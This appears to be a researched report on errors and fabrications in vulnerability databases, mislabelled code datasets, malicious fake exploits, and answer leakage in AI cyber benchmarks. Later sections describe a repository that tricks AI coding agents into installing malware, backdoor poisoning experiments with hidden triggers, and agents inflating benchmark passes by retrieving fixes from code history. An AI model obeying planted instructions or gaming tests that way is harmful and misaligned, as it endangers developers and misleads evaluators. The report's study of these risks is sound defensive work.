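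AI enrichment would also cause a problem for evaluations. Researchers use NVD fields as the correct answers when they test whether a model can rate a flaw's severity or name its weakness class. If a model wrote those fields, the test would partly measure agreement with that model. A related model would tend to score well because it makes the same mistakes, and a better model would lose points wherever it disagreed with a wrong label. Evaluators would need to keep a set of records that people have labelled without help from AI, and these will become scarcer as automation spreads.

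## Weakness classes and the accuracy of labels

The NVD's labels contained many mistakes before NIST started to automate the labelling. AI researchers rely heavily on the weakness class, which even experts find hard to assign.

MITRE has published the Common Weakness Enumeration for 20 years. The latest edition, 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026 and describes 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). The weaknesses form a tree that runs from broad to specific. CWE-664, one of the broadest, covers almost any mishandling of memory, files or connections. One branch below it narrows to errors with the bounds of a memory buffer (CWE-119), then to reading outside those bounds (CWE-125), and then to reading past the end of the buffer (CWE-126).

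Numbering authorities and NVD analysts can each add a weakness class to a record. MITRE asks them to choose the most specific class that describes the root cause of the flaw, rather than the damage it does. It also marks each class as allowed, discouraged or prohibited for labelling.

### One record with two classes

CVE-2024-42477 is a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The program used a field in incoming data without checking it, so an attacker could make it read past the end of a buffer. NVD's *CVE-2024-42477 Detail* (2024) lists two weakness classes for the flaw. GitHub, the numbering authority, chose CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. NIST chose CWE-401, a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs.

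Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* that the evidence supports GitHub's label, because the program released its memory normally. They traced the error to NIST's analysis three days after publication, when the right class was already on the record. The description probably caused the error by warning of "memory data leakage", which sounds much like a memory leak but means that an attacker could read data out of memory.

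The severity scores suggest the same misreading. NIST scored the flaw 7.5, assuming that an attack can stop the program but reveals no data, as one would expect if the program ran out of memory. GitHub scored it 5.3, assuming that an attack reveals some data and leaves the program running. CIRCL's copy of the record marks NIST's class "Primary" and GitHub's "Secondary", so a tool that reads only the primary class gets the wrong one.

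Other disagreements arise less from carelessness than because CVE descriptions mostly cover what an attacker can achieve, while the class is supposed to identify the programmer's mistake. In one 2026 flaw, a program encrypted messages with random numbers that could repeat, although the encryption method is safe only if each number is used once. The right class is CWE-323, which covers this reuse, but the NVD lists CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which is a consequence of the mistake.

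The NVD also works from only part of the CWE list, so a numbering authority can sometimes pick a more specific class than an NVD analyst can. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), NVD staff gave this as one cause of disagreement. Two analysts can also both be right when they choose classes at different levels of the CWE tree. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found that the NVD and the software company Red Hat gave different classes to 44.3 per cent of the flaws that both had classified. One was a flaw in curl that the NVD called an out-of-bounds write and Red Hat called a buffer error, the parent class of out-of-bounds write.

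The NVD grades numbering authorities by how often their weakness classes match its own. NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gives VulnCheck, a security company, the lowest of three grades because its classes matched in 25 of 42 cases. In one mismatch, VulnCheck had entered CWE-1282, a hardware weakness, where NIST had CWE-1284, which concerns unchecked quantities in input. NIST's stated reason was that a more specific class was available, but a mistyped digit seems more likely. The grading treats NIST's class as correct, though the llama.cpp record shows that it is sometimes wrong.

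### How often the classes are wrong

Nong and colleagues built an AI tool, CWEAgent, to check weakness classes on a large scale. It reads a flaw's description, the developers' advisory and the code before and after the repair, then chooses a class from the 842 entries that MITRE allows for labelling, without seeing the NVD's class. A second model then compares the two answers and decides whether the NVD's class is the same, defensible or contradicted by the evidence. The team ran the tool on 15,556 flaws in open-source software that were published between 2017 and 2026 and have a public fix.

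| Result | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Tool and NVD chose the same class | 49.7% |
| Different classes, both defensible | 31.4% |
| Evidence contradicts the NVD's class | 3.6% |
| NVD right, tool wrong | 15.3% |

Two of the researchers checked all 564 flaws in the third row by hand and confirmed that 434 were mislabelled, or 2.8 per cent of the sample. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the second model caught only 84 per cent of known mislabels in a separate test. The NVD's classes are rarely wrong, but many are vague. More than 16 per cent of the flaws had a class that MITRE discourages or prohibits, such as "Improper Input Validation", which could describe a large share of all flaws.

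The tool was wrong about four times as often as the NVD. It did better in an earlier test, choosing the exact class for 85 of 100 flaws, but the team had kept only flaws whose class was beyond dispute. Nong and colleagues suggest using the tool to draft classes for the NVD's backlog, at about seven cents and one minute per flaw. They would have a human make the final choice, and the last row of the table strongly supports this.

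The type of flaw and the authority that numbered it are better guides to label accuracy than severity. The tool and the NVD chose the same class for 49.1 per cent of critical flaws and 50.3 per cent of medium ones, so researchers can't get clean labels by keeping only the serious flaws. The tool and the NVD agreed on 89 per cent of cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, but the evidence contradicted the NVD's class for 12 per cent of flaws labelled as heap-based buffer overflows. They agreed on 84 per cent of flaws numbered by Wordfence, a WordPress security company, and 46 per cent of those numbered by GitHub.

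These errors would be hard to correct with rules because the 434 confirmed mislabels involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right classes. Four in five of the mislabels put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses.

### Attack catalogues and knowledge tests

CWE describes mistakes in software, and two other MITRE catalogues describe what attackers do. ATT&CK draws on reports of real intrusions to sort attackers' behaviour into tactics (goals such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals). CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists more than 500 general methods of attack and links them to the weaknesses they exploit. In the case of React2Shell, the mistake is CWE-502, the attack is CAPEC's "Object Injection", and a criminal who uses it to break into a company's website is using the ATT&CK technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application".

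Such catalogues convert easily into exam questions with fixed answers. CTIBench, which Alam, Bhusal and colleagues released in 2024, tests language models with multiple-choice questions drawn from sources such as ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC. In another task, the model has to name the CWE class that fits a CVE description. These tests are easy to run because they need no software setup. But they mostly measure recall of public documents that were probably in the model's training data, and a model that can name a technique may not be able to carry it out.

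The answers can also be unreliable when they come from the NVD. In Nong and colleagues' sample, the NVD had the best-supported class for about 65 per cent of the flaws, counting both those where the tool agreed and those where only the NVD was right. A model that always named the best-supported class would therefore score about 65 per cent on exact agreement with the NVD. A model that had learned the NVD's labelling patterns could score higher, for example by answering "Exposure of Sensitive Information" whenever a description mentions stolen data.

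New editions of the catalogues can also make old questions out of date. CWE 5.0 made major changes to 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries. Many are probably changes of format, but a question about which entry is the parent of another may now have a different answer.

### Who pays, and how the lists cover AI

MITRE runs both CAPEC and CWE with funding from CISA. ATT&CK began as an internal MITRE research project, and companies that join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense pay for some of the research that extends it. Much of the work on CWE is voluntary. MITRE thanked 26 people, mostly from chip companies and universities, for their work on a single hardware weakness added in version 5.0. That version also uses a new file format that will break some tools that read the list, so MITRE is publishing a parallel version, 4.21, in the old format.

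MITRE has gradually added weaknesses in AI systems to CWE. With an AI working group, it created CWE-1427 in November 2024 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In September 2025 it added CWE-1434, for unsafe settings that control how a model generates its output. In April 2026 it collected the entries related to AI into one view, and in version 5.0 entries can record the stage of building an AI system at which a weakness arises. MITRE lists attacks on AI systems in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK.

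New kinds of flaw fit awkwardly into the old CWE hierarchy. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of MITRE's entry, lists CWE-1427 under CWE-77, command injection. Programmers usually prevent command injection by keeping commands separate from data, but according to the entry, a language model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

In one AI chat program, a malicious document could use prompt injection to plant code in a web page. The numbering authority assigned the flaw two cross-site scripting classes, and the NVD added CWE-77, the class for command injection. Nong and colleagues count that addition as an error because the attack runs no system command. But MITRE now treats prompt injection as a kind of command injection, so the NVD's choice looks more defensible than their audit suggests.

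### How datasets label code

Training a model to detect vulnerable code takes thousands of examples labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Labelling them all by hand would take too long, so researchers have usually worked backwards from the CVE catalogue. They follow a record's links to the commit that fixed the flaw. For each function the commit changed, they label the old version vulnerable, and they label the unchanged functions safe. BigVul and DiverseVul, two widely used datasets of C and C++ code, were built this way.

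Labels can be wrong because developers often change other things in the same commit as a fix. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to zstd, Facebook's data compression library. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one contained the flaw, a missing check on the space left in a buffer. In the other three, the developers had only added debugging messages. The record's weakness class, race condition (an error of timing), was also doubtful.

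The method also works poorly when a fix only adds code, because the old version then has no faulty line to mark. The "safe" label is a guess too, because the function may contain a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Weakness classes can also be wrong. *R+R* (2025) examined a dataset for training repair tools and found many samples with the wrong class. Some came from changes unrelated to the CVE. In other cases, the two older datasets used to build this one gave different classes because they had copied them from the NVD before and after the NVD changed them.

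PrimeVul (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule. It labels a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that the fix changed, or if the NVD's description points to it. This loses many real examples but removes most of the functions that a fix changed but that weren't vulnerable. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) drops commits that only change tests, formatting or the arrangement of the code. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) grades the reliability of each label in a dataset of 503,332 functions, although it still uses the NVD's weakness classes without checking them.

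### What the audits found

Early audits were small because checking one function by hand is slow. Croft and colleagues reported in 2023 that between 20 and 71 per cent of the "vulnerable" labels were inaccurate, depending on the dataset. Risse and colleagues later examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and judged that only 39 were vulnerable in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. They also found that 53 of 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities had used BigVul, Devign or ReVeal, all old datasets.

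Zhang and Chen checked all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuilt each program as it stood before the fix, wrote inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and ran them on the old and new versions. It could confirm a label only if a run showed a defect that the function itself caused. If no run did, the agent could reject the label only by showing that the disputed code had run under a suitable attack and explaining from the source why the function did not cause the flaw.

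| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The BigVul result is close to the 39 in 100 that Risse and colleagues found by hand. PrimeVul's stricter rule clearly made its labels more accurate. Zhang and Chen also judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its decisions, and agreed with at least 90 per cent of them in every group. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about 77 per cent of the time, as often as Risse's and Croft's teams agreed with each other.

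In most of its disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent had confirmed a function that they considered safe. The agent counts any real defect, even one unrelated to the CVE, so the share of functions that contain the flaw described in the CVE record is probably lower than the "Confirmed" column shows. The audit cost about $60,000, or $1.67 a function, cheap enough that future datasets could include such checks from the start.

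Finding the right commit is easier than finding the right function. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) checked 200 commits by hand to estimate how often they were correctly labelled as security fixes or not. It put the accuracy at 92 per cent in one dataset and 79.8 per cent in a second that also included fixes with no CVE number. The difference suggests that a CVE number is good evidence that a commit fixed a security flaw.

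### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector is right about a share *a* of functions, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong. It scores a point when it and the label are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must then agree. If the detector's errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors, its measured accuracy is

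*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time is tested on 1,000 functions, 20 per cent of which have wrong labels. Of the 800 functions with correct labels, it gets 760 right. Of the 200 with wrong labels, it gets 190 right but is marked wrong on them, while the 10 it gets wrong are marked right. Its measured accuracy is therefore 77 per cent (770 out of 1,000). Even a perfect detector would score only 80 per cent.

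Wrong labels also make detectors harder to tell apart. A second detector with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would score 71 per cent, so the ten-point gap between the two would measure as six. A researcher who tested each detector on its own random sample would need about six times as many functions to show the difference with the same confidence.

The formula fails if the detector has learned the labels' errors, which is likely when the training and test data come from the same dataset. BigVul's errors are systematic because its labelling rule marks everything a security fix touched as vulnerable. A model can learn to recognise the kind of code such commits tend to touch, and its test score will rise as a result. The next table uses the same 1,000 invented functions. All three detectors are right about 760 of the 800 correctly labelled functions, but they reproduce different numbers of the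 200 wrong labels.

| Detector | Wrong labels it reproduces | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the labels | 10 | 95% | 77% |
| Learned half of the labels' errors | 100 | 86% | 86% |
| Learned all of the labels' errors | 200 | 76% | 96% |

The measured scores rank the detectors in reverse order. They are too low for a detector that reproduces fewer than half of the wrong labels and too high for one that reproduces more than half.

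Zhang and Chen's results suggest that real detectors have learned such label errors. They trained five detectors on the original labels of BigVul and DiverseVul, then scored them against the corrected labels. F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions it finds), fell for all five on both datasets. It should have risen if the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. On BigVul, the precision of one detector, LineVul, fell from 91 to 47 per cent.

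Part of that fall occurred because the corrected test also leaves out the undecided functions. But when Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions as well, LineVul's precision was 76 per cent. The drop from 76 to 47 per cent came from functions that were wrongly labelled vulnerable in BigVul and that LineVul also flagged.

Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. But on BigVul, most of the gain disappeared when the relabelled functions were left out of the test, so retraining seems mainly to have taught the detectors to stop flagging the kind of harmless function that had been mislabelled as vulnerable. When Zhang and Chen merged the three corrected datasets, the best detector found only 40 per cent of the vulnerable functions. The detectors are small models trained for one task, so the result is weak evidence about the agents that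 do well on CyberGym, where a program has to crash before the agent scores.

Detectors pick up other shortcuts from their data too. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial examples, puts the weakness class in the file name, so a model that sees the name does not need to read the code. In JavaVulBench, the UniXcoder detector had an F1 of 0.45 when the researchers split the functions at random, and 0.30 when they tested it only on projects absent from training. Some of what it had learned was therefore specific to the training projects.

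Labelling the test set by a different method than the training set would expose much of this, because a detector does not score higher by reproducing errors that are absent from the test labels.

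## False, malicious and low-quality entries

Most of the wrong labels in BigVul came from honest mistakes about real flaws. The open databases also hold records of flaws that don't exist, and public code archives hold files that criminals uploaded for security researchers to run. Both get in because almost anyone can report a flaw, request a CVE number or publish code, but most of the good material gets in the same way.

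### Reports that waste maintainers' time

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The Russian-language article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) ("curl resumes taking vulnerability reports after a month's break") traces the pause to an overload that began in 2025. Many reports that year came from automated tools and read like detailed research but described no real vulnerability. By January 2026 the share of reports that curl could confirm had fallen from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

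Junk reports take a lot of time because people have to disprove them. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's lead developer explains that assessing a report takes from a few hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven people on the security team. The team was then receiving three or four reports a week, or about 180 a year. If 5 per cent were confirmed, about 170 of those would have led to no vulnerability.

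Daniel Stenberg tried several ways to stop junk reports to curl, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. Curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, so a lucky guess could no longer earn money.

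When curl returned to HackerOne, its former reporting platform, in March, the reports it received had changed. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports confirmed at 15 to 16 per cent, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The end of the bounty may have helped, but better AI models probably explain more of the change, because maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. By October, every recent report to curl had involved AI in some way. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) describes these reports as typically accurate but far too long.

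Better reports did not reduce the work of curl's maintainers. At twice the 2025 rate, curl would receive about 360 reports a year, and if 15 per cent are vulnerabilities, roughly 300 are not. Most of the maintainers' effort now goes into deciding whether a real bug is also a security flaw. On 5 November, for example, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects for free, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

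The 11 per cent figure slightly understates the scanner's performance, because curl had recently raised its standard for classing a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, 80 per cent of the scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of 43 per cent for reports earlier in the year. A model that is good at finding bugs but reports them all as vulnerabilities makes the ordinary ones look more urgent than they are.

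Other organisations described similar problems at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Several said that obvious junk was disappearing, but that wrong reports now looked professional. Maintainers can therefore no longer sort reports by how well they are written.

### Records of flaws that don't exist

In the same week, false records for SQLite, a database engine used inside many other programs, appeared in the CVE catalogue. They came from a newly created GitHub repository. The account behind it had published 55 advisories, many about SQLite. Berger (2026) reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that his team at the security company JFrog found 54 of the 55 to be fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

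The team compared six of the SQLite records with the source code of the versions they listed, compiled the official releases, and ran each advisory's own proof of concept under a sanitizer. None of the proofs of concept caused a crash. One record placed the flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in that version. Another described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file said to contain the fix had not changed since the previous release.

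The records still passed through the whole system. The NVD scored two of the six at 9.8 out of 10, and Red Hat initially scored one of those at 10.0. The NVD had processed these records, although Berger blames its backlog for the failure. Its analysts don't run exploits, so a fully staffed NVD might have made the same mistake.

People who knew the software quickly recognised the records as false. A package maintainer closed a Red Hat tracker, *Bug 2507902* (Nair, 2026), less than five hours after it was opened on the morning of 28 July, calling two of the records "completely bogus". Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, warned users the next day in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026). MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, writes that MITRE and most other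 authorities that assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in other people's software work on an "honor system", trusting the requester because they often lack the money, or access to the software, to check.

Berger thinks a language model wrote the advisories, based partly on GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. Such detectors make mistakes, but the case that the records are false doesn't depend on GPTZero's result. It is unclear whether the account's owner meant to deceive anyone or trusted a model's output.

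Withdrawals on this scale are unusual. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted rejected and disputed records on 7 January 2026.

| Year in the CVE number | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 86 (0.28%) | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 190 (0.49%) | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 103 (0.25%) | 120 |

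Rejections before publication are mostly routine administration, for example when an authority reserves a number and then discovers a duplicate. Rejections after publication are the column that matters to a reader of the catalogue, and they are very few. If MITRE had published all 54 in the fabricated batch, they would equal about half the 2025 figure, so the 2026 rate is likely to depend heavily on a few incidents like this one.

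Rejections also undercount bad records, because a record normally stays until somebody objects. Studies that test the records find more. *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) matched 497 CVE records to the blockchain programs they describe and refuted six of the claims, or 1.2 per cent. *X.js* (2026) ran the proofs of concept in advisories for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The study's software rejected 81 proofs because of what they could actually do, and a manual check of ten of these found nine invalid. If that rate held for all 81, about 73 of the 1,616 advisories in the groups the researchers sampled, or 4.5 per cent, would have invalid proofs. Ten is a small sample, though, and an invalid proof can accompany a real flaw.

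Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026) gives the highest estimate. VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE record, counted 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025, while the CVE catalogue published more than 48,000 records. Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 records, about 8 per cent, do not describe distinct vulnerabilities. Some come from people who collect CVE numbers by reporting the same flaw in each renamed copy of a hobby program. The two counts also differ in how they split flaws and assign them to years, so 8 per cent is not a rate of false records. VulnDB judged only 311 disclosures in 2025 not to be vulnerabilities at all, so fabrications appear to be much rarer than duplicates.

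### Exploits that carry malware

A false record wastes the reader's time, but a malicious proof of concept can take over the reader's computer. The fake React2Shell exploits that Davidson warned about didn't work, but criminals also publish code that appears to test a new flaw and infects the computer it runs on.

There are enough public exploits for fakes to go unnoticed among them, but too few to meet demand. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* found about 19,000 exploit repositories on GitHub, covering 2.5 per cent of CVE records, and the delay between a record and its first exploit has shrunk each year. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) searched more sources and found a public proof of concept for 21.1 per cent of records. A researcher in a hurry to test for a new flaw may therefore find only one exploit, published by someone they don't know.

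The French security companies YesWeHack and Sekoia found at least seven repositories of fake exploit code that delivered a program called ChocoPoC, which stole passwords, browser cookies and command histories, according to SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026). A quick reading of the exploit code would not reveal the malware, which came with a package that the code needed to run. The package was downloaded about 2,400 times, which is an upper limit on infections because automated services also download new packages.

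A separate campaign used fake security tools on GitHub to infect more than 2,000 PCs (Paganini, 2026, *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware*). These counts cover only known campaigns, so they are little help in estimating the share of exploit repositories that are malicious. Seven out of 19,000 would be 0.04 per cent, but that is a minimum, because nobody in these cases tried to check all 19,000.

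### What an AI agent looks up

An AI defender can take in false material when it consults a database or downloads code. Berger describes what might happen with the SQLite records. A triage agent would see a critical score and open an urgent ticket. A patching agent would search for a function that doesn't exist in the installed version, and might then change something else. The prediction is reasonable, but JFrog did not test it on an agent.

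The incident also offers some evidence that an agent that can read the source code is well placed to catch this kind of fake. According to Hipp, the Linux company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Fakes are a greater danger to a tool that reads only the records and ranks thousands of flaws by score. Such a tool might give the fakes more weight because the NVD and CISA agreed, although neither had checked the flaws independently.

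Running a proof of concept to check an entry creates another problem, because the proof may be malware. Attackers have already begun to target AI agents. *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a repository that leads AI coding agents to install a program giving criminals remote access to the developer's Windows PC. This attack took place outside the laboratory, but it targeted coding agents rather than agents that check vulnerability entries, and judging how well it worked would require a count of its victims.

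Evaluations rarely include such attacks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may query a vulnerability database or fetch exploit code during a test, and that these sources may return false or deliberately crafted data. It recommends recording what an agent reads and tracing how the agent uses it. The article reports no experiment, so it gives no figure for how often bad data misleads agents.

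Fabricated records are less of a problem for benchmarks that run software. CyberGym requires a crash, and CVE-Bench's developers wrote a working exploit for each task, so a flaw that doesn't exist could not have passed either test. A test that asks a model to classify CVE descriptions has no such check, so its questions can be based on false records.

### What a model learns in training

False material can also enter a model's training data, where it may affect answers long after the original entry is gone. A copy of the CVE catalogue made on 29 July 2026 would include fabricated SQLite records that MITRE rejected two days later. Checking each record's current status before training would identify those records, but not bad entries that nobody has noticed.

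The greater worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that good examples can sometimes strengthen the effect of a few bad ones instead of diluting it.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction to the training data, the new copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect.

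Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't determine whether German goes with the task (continuing a list) or the trigger (Michael), because the two always occur together. In training, the model tends to link German to the task, and this link has no effect on its answers to ordinary questions. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

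The same pattern appeared with other kinds of data. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed the model cheating on its tasks under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under a normal instruction did not change. A company that tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

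None of these experiments used security data, and the language models were far smaller than commercial ones. The effect also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. When the researchers trained a model on outdated bird names to make it write like someone from the nineteenth century, 600 such examples in a large clean set produced the old-fashioned style in 77.3 per cent of triggered answers, but 100 produced it in only 7.7 per cent. The 54 fabricated advisories were fewer still and had no evident trigger, so they probably did little to any model beyond teaching it some false facts. The evidence that poisoned training data could harm an AI defender comes from experiments on other tasks, and investigators have not found such harm in use.

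### Checks that keep the resources open

Speakers at the CVE Program's forum wanted reporters to supply a proof of concept. Stenberg says producing one takes "just a prompt or two", so this requirement is now much easier to meet than it was. But the SQLite advisories included proofs too, so the requirement works only if somebody runs them. It also can't be a strict pass-or-fail test. Wei and colleagues tested public proofs and got fewer than half of them to work, and rejecting the rest would have removed many genuine flaws.

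Automation could make the checking affordable. Zhang and Chen's agent rebuilt programs and ran test inputs for $1.67 a function. At that rate, testing 100,000 records a year would cost about $167,000, less than half a per cent of the award for running the CVE catalogue. The real cost would be higher, because many programs are harder to set up and the tests would have to run on isolated machines in case a proof contained malware. Commercial software without public code would still go untested. The proofs could stay private, since publishing them all would give attackers working code for the four in five flaws that now have no such code in public.

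A simpler check is whether the files and functions named in a report exist. MINT, a tool that Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented at the forum, does this and then writes a summary for a human reviewer. It would probably have flagged at least three of JFrog's six SQLite records, which cited functions or lines that don't exist. A false report that cited real files and functions would pass this check.

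Judging reporters by their record has serious drawbacks. The data is poor. In *Never Emitted* (2026), 249 of the 303 records from GitHub list the source of discovery as unknown, even though the linked advisory often names the reporter. People can also open new accounts, as curl found, and a strict reputation rule would have shut out a first-time finder like Otto. Reputation is better used to decide which reports to read first than which to accept.

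A digital signature on a record would show only who published it and that nobody had altered it since, which would help someone who downloads a copy from a third party. Signatures would not have stopped the SQLite fabrications, because MITRE itself published them. They would be more useful for exploits, where a researcher could check that a file came from the person who found the flaw.

Asking the software's developers before publishing would have worked best in the SQLite case, but Hipp says MITRE never contacted them. The developers could control their own records by becoming a numbering authority, but Hipp looked at the procedure and declined, saying he already had "enough process" in his life. Developers can't be given a veto, because some companies would use it to hide real flaws. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, less than three weeks after the rejections, record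 plans to review duplicates and credit for AI-found flaws, but no change to how MITRE checks requests from the public.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can read these reports before a fix exists, but over 90 per cent of past submissions fell below high severity. Each new report carries the label "ASSESS" until the maintainers reach a verdict. The CVE catalogue could adopt a similar label for records that neither the software's developers nor an independent test has confirmed. MITRE could then keep accepting requests from strangers, and an AI agent reading the record would have a reason to check the code before acting on a score of 9.8.

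## How published answers raise AI scores on cyber tests

Even accurate public records cause a problem for evaluators, because they contain the answers. Once developers fix a flaw in an open-source project, anyone can read the advisory, compare the code before and after the fix, and often download an input or exploit that triggers the flaw. Defenders need this information, but CyberGym, ExploitGym and CVE-Bench take their tasks from the same flaws, so a model can sometimes pass by remembering or finding a published answer.

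### Training exposure and lookup during the test

A model can learn an answer from its training data or look it up during the test. Researchers call both contamination, but they need different remedies. Testing on new flaws keeps the model from recalling answers it saw in training, but it can still find them through a web search because the fixes for new flaws are also published online. Cutting off internet access prevents the search but not the recall.

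Training data can raise a model's test score in several ways, which Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) group in *Benchmark Contamination* by which remedy fails against them. The data may include the benchmark's questions and answers. Keeping the questions private prevents that, but the data can still include the documents the questions are based on, such as the advisory and the developers' fix. Angulo and colleagues call this kind of leak endemic in cybersecurity, because experts have to document a flaw publicly before anyone can build a test on it.

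A model may also have been trained on the outcomes it is asked to predict. If a test asks which 2024 flaws attackers later exploited, a model trained on the 2025 KEV catalogue can recall the answer. Even a new flaw may follow such a familiar pattern that the model recognises it without doing the analysis the test is supposed to measure.

During a test, an agent may search the web for a solution or find one on the machine it is working on. A copy of a project's code can include its history, with the later commit that contains the fix. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a test of general programming, which found that 18 to 25 per cent of Claude Opus passes relied on such histories. Whether an agent looks up an answer depends on which tools it has in that run and how it uses them, so a benchmark's developers can't promise that scores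 are free of lookup, and only the people who ran the test can check.

### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model has had some access to the answers for 70 of them. It solves 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the other 30. (These figures are invented.) It passes 56 + 12 = 68 tasks, so its published score is 0.68, but its ability on flaws it has never seen is 0.4. In general, if a share *e* of the tasks is exposed, and the model succeeds at rate *s* on exposed tasks and rate *u* on unseen ones, its score is

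*es* + (1 − *e*)*u*

This is higher than *u* by *e*(*s* − *u*), here 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The inflation depends on how much of the test is exposed and how much the exposure helps. If the published material doesn't help the model, *s* equals *u* and even complete exposure does not inflate the score.

Exposure can also make a test rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has an earlier knowledge cutoff, so only 20 per cent of the tasks are exposed. If it solves 80 per cent of those, as the first model does, and half of the unseen tasks, it scores 56 per cent overall. It is better on new flaws but scores 12 points lower than the first model.

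Newer models usually have later training cutoffs, so the exposed share of a fixed benchmark grows from one model to the next. If that share rises from 30 to 90 per cent while ability stays the same, the first model's score rises from 0.52 to 0.76, which would look like rapid progress on a chart.

### Scores before and after the knowledge cutoff

An evaluator who knew which tasks were exposed could calculate the 0.4 directly from the other 30. Nobody outside the company that trained the model knows this, but the model's knowledge cutoff is a rough guide, since a flaw disclosed after the cutoff should not be in the training data. Wang and colleagues used the cutoff to check CyberGym, testing four models that each had more than 50 flaws disclosed after their cutoff.

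| Model | Solved, disclosed before the cutoff | Solved, disclosed after the cutoff | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
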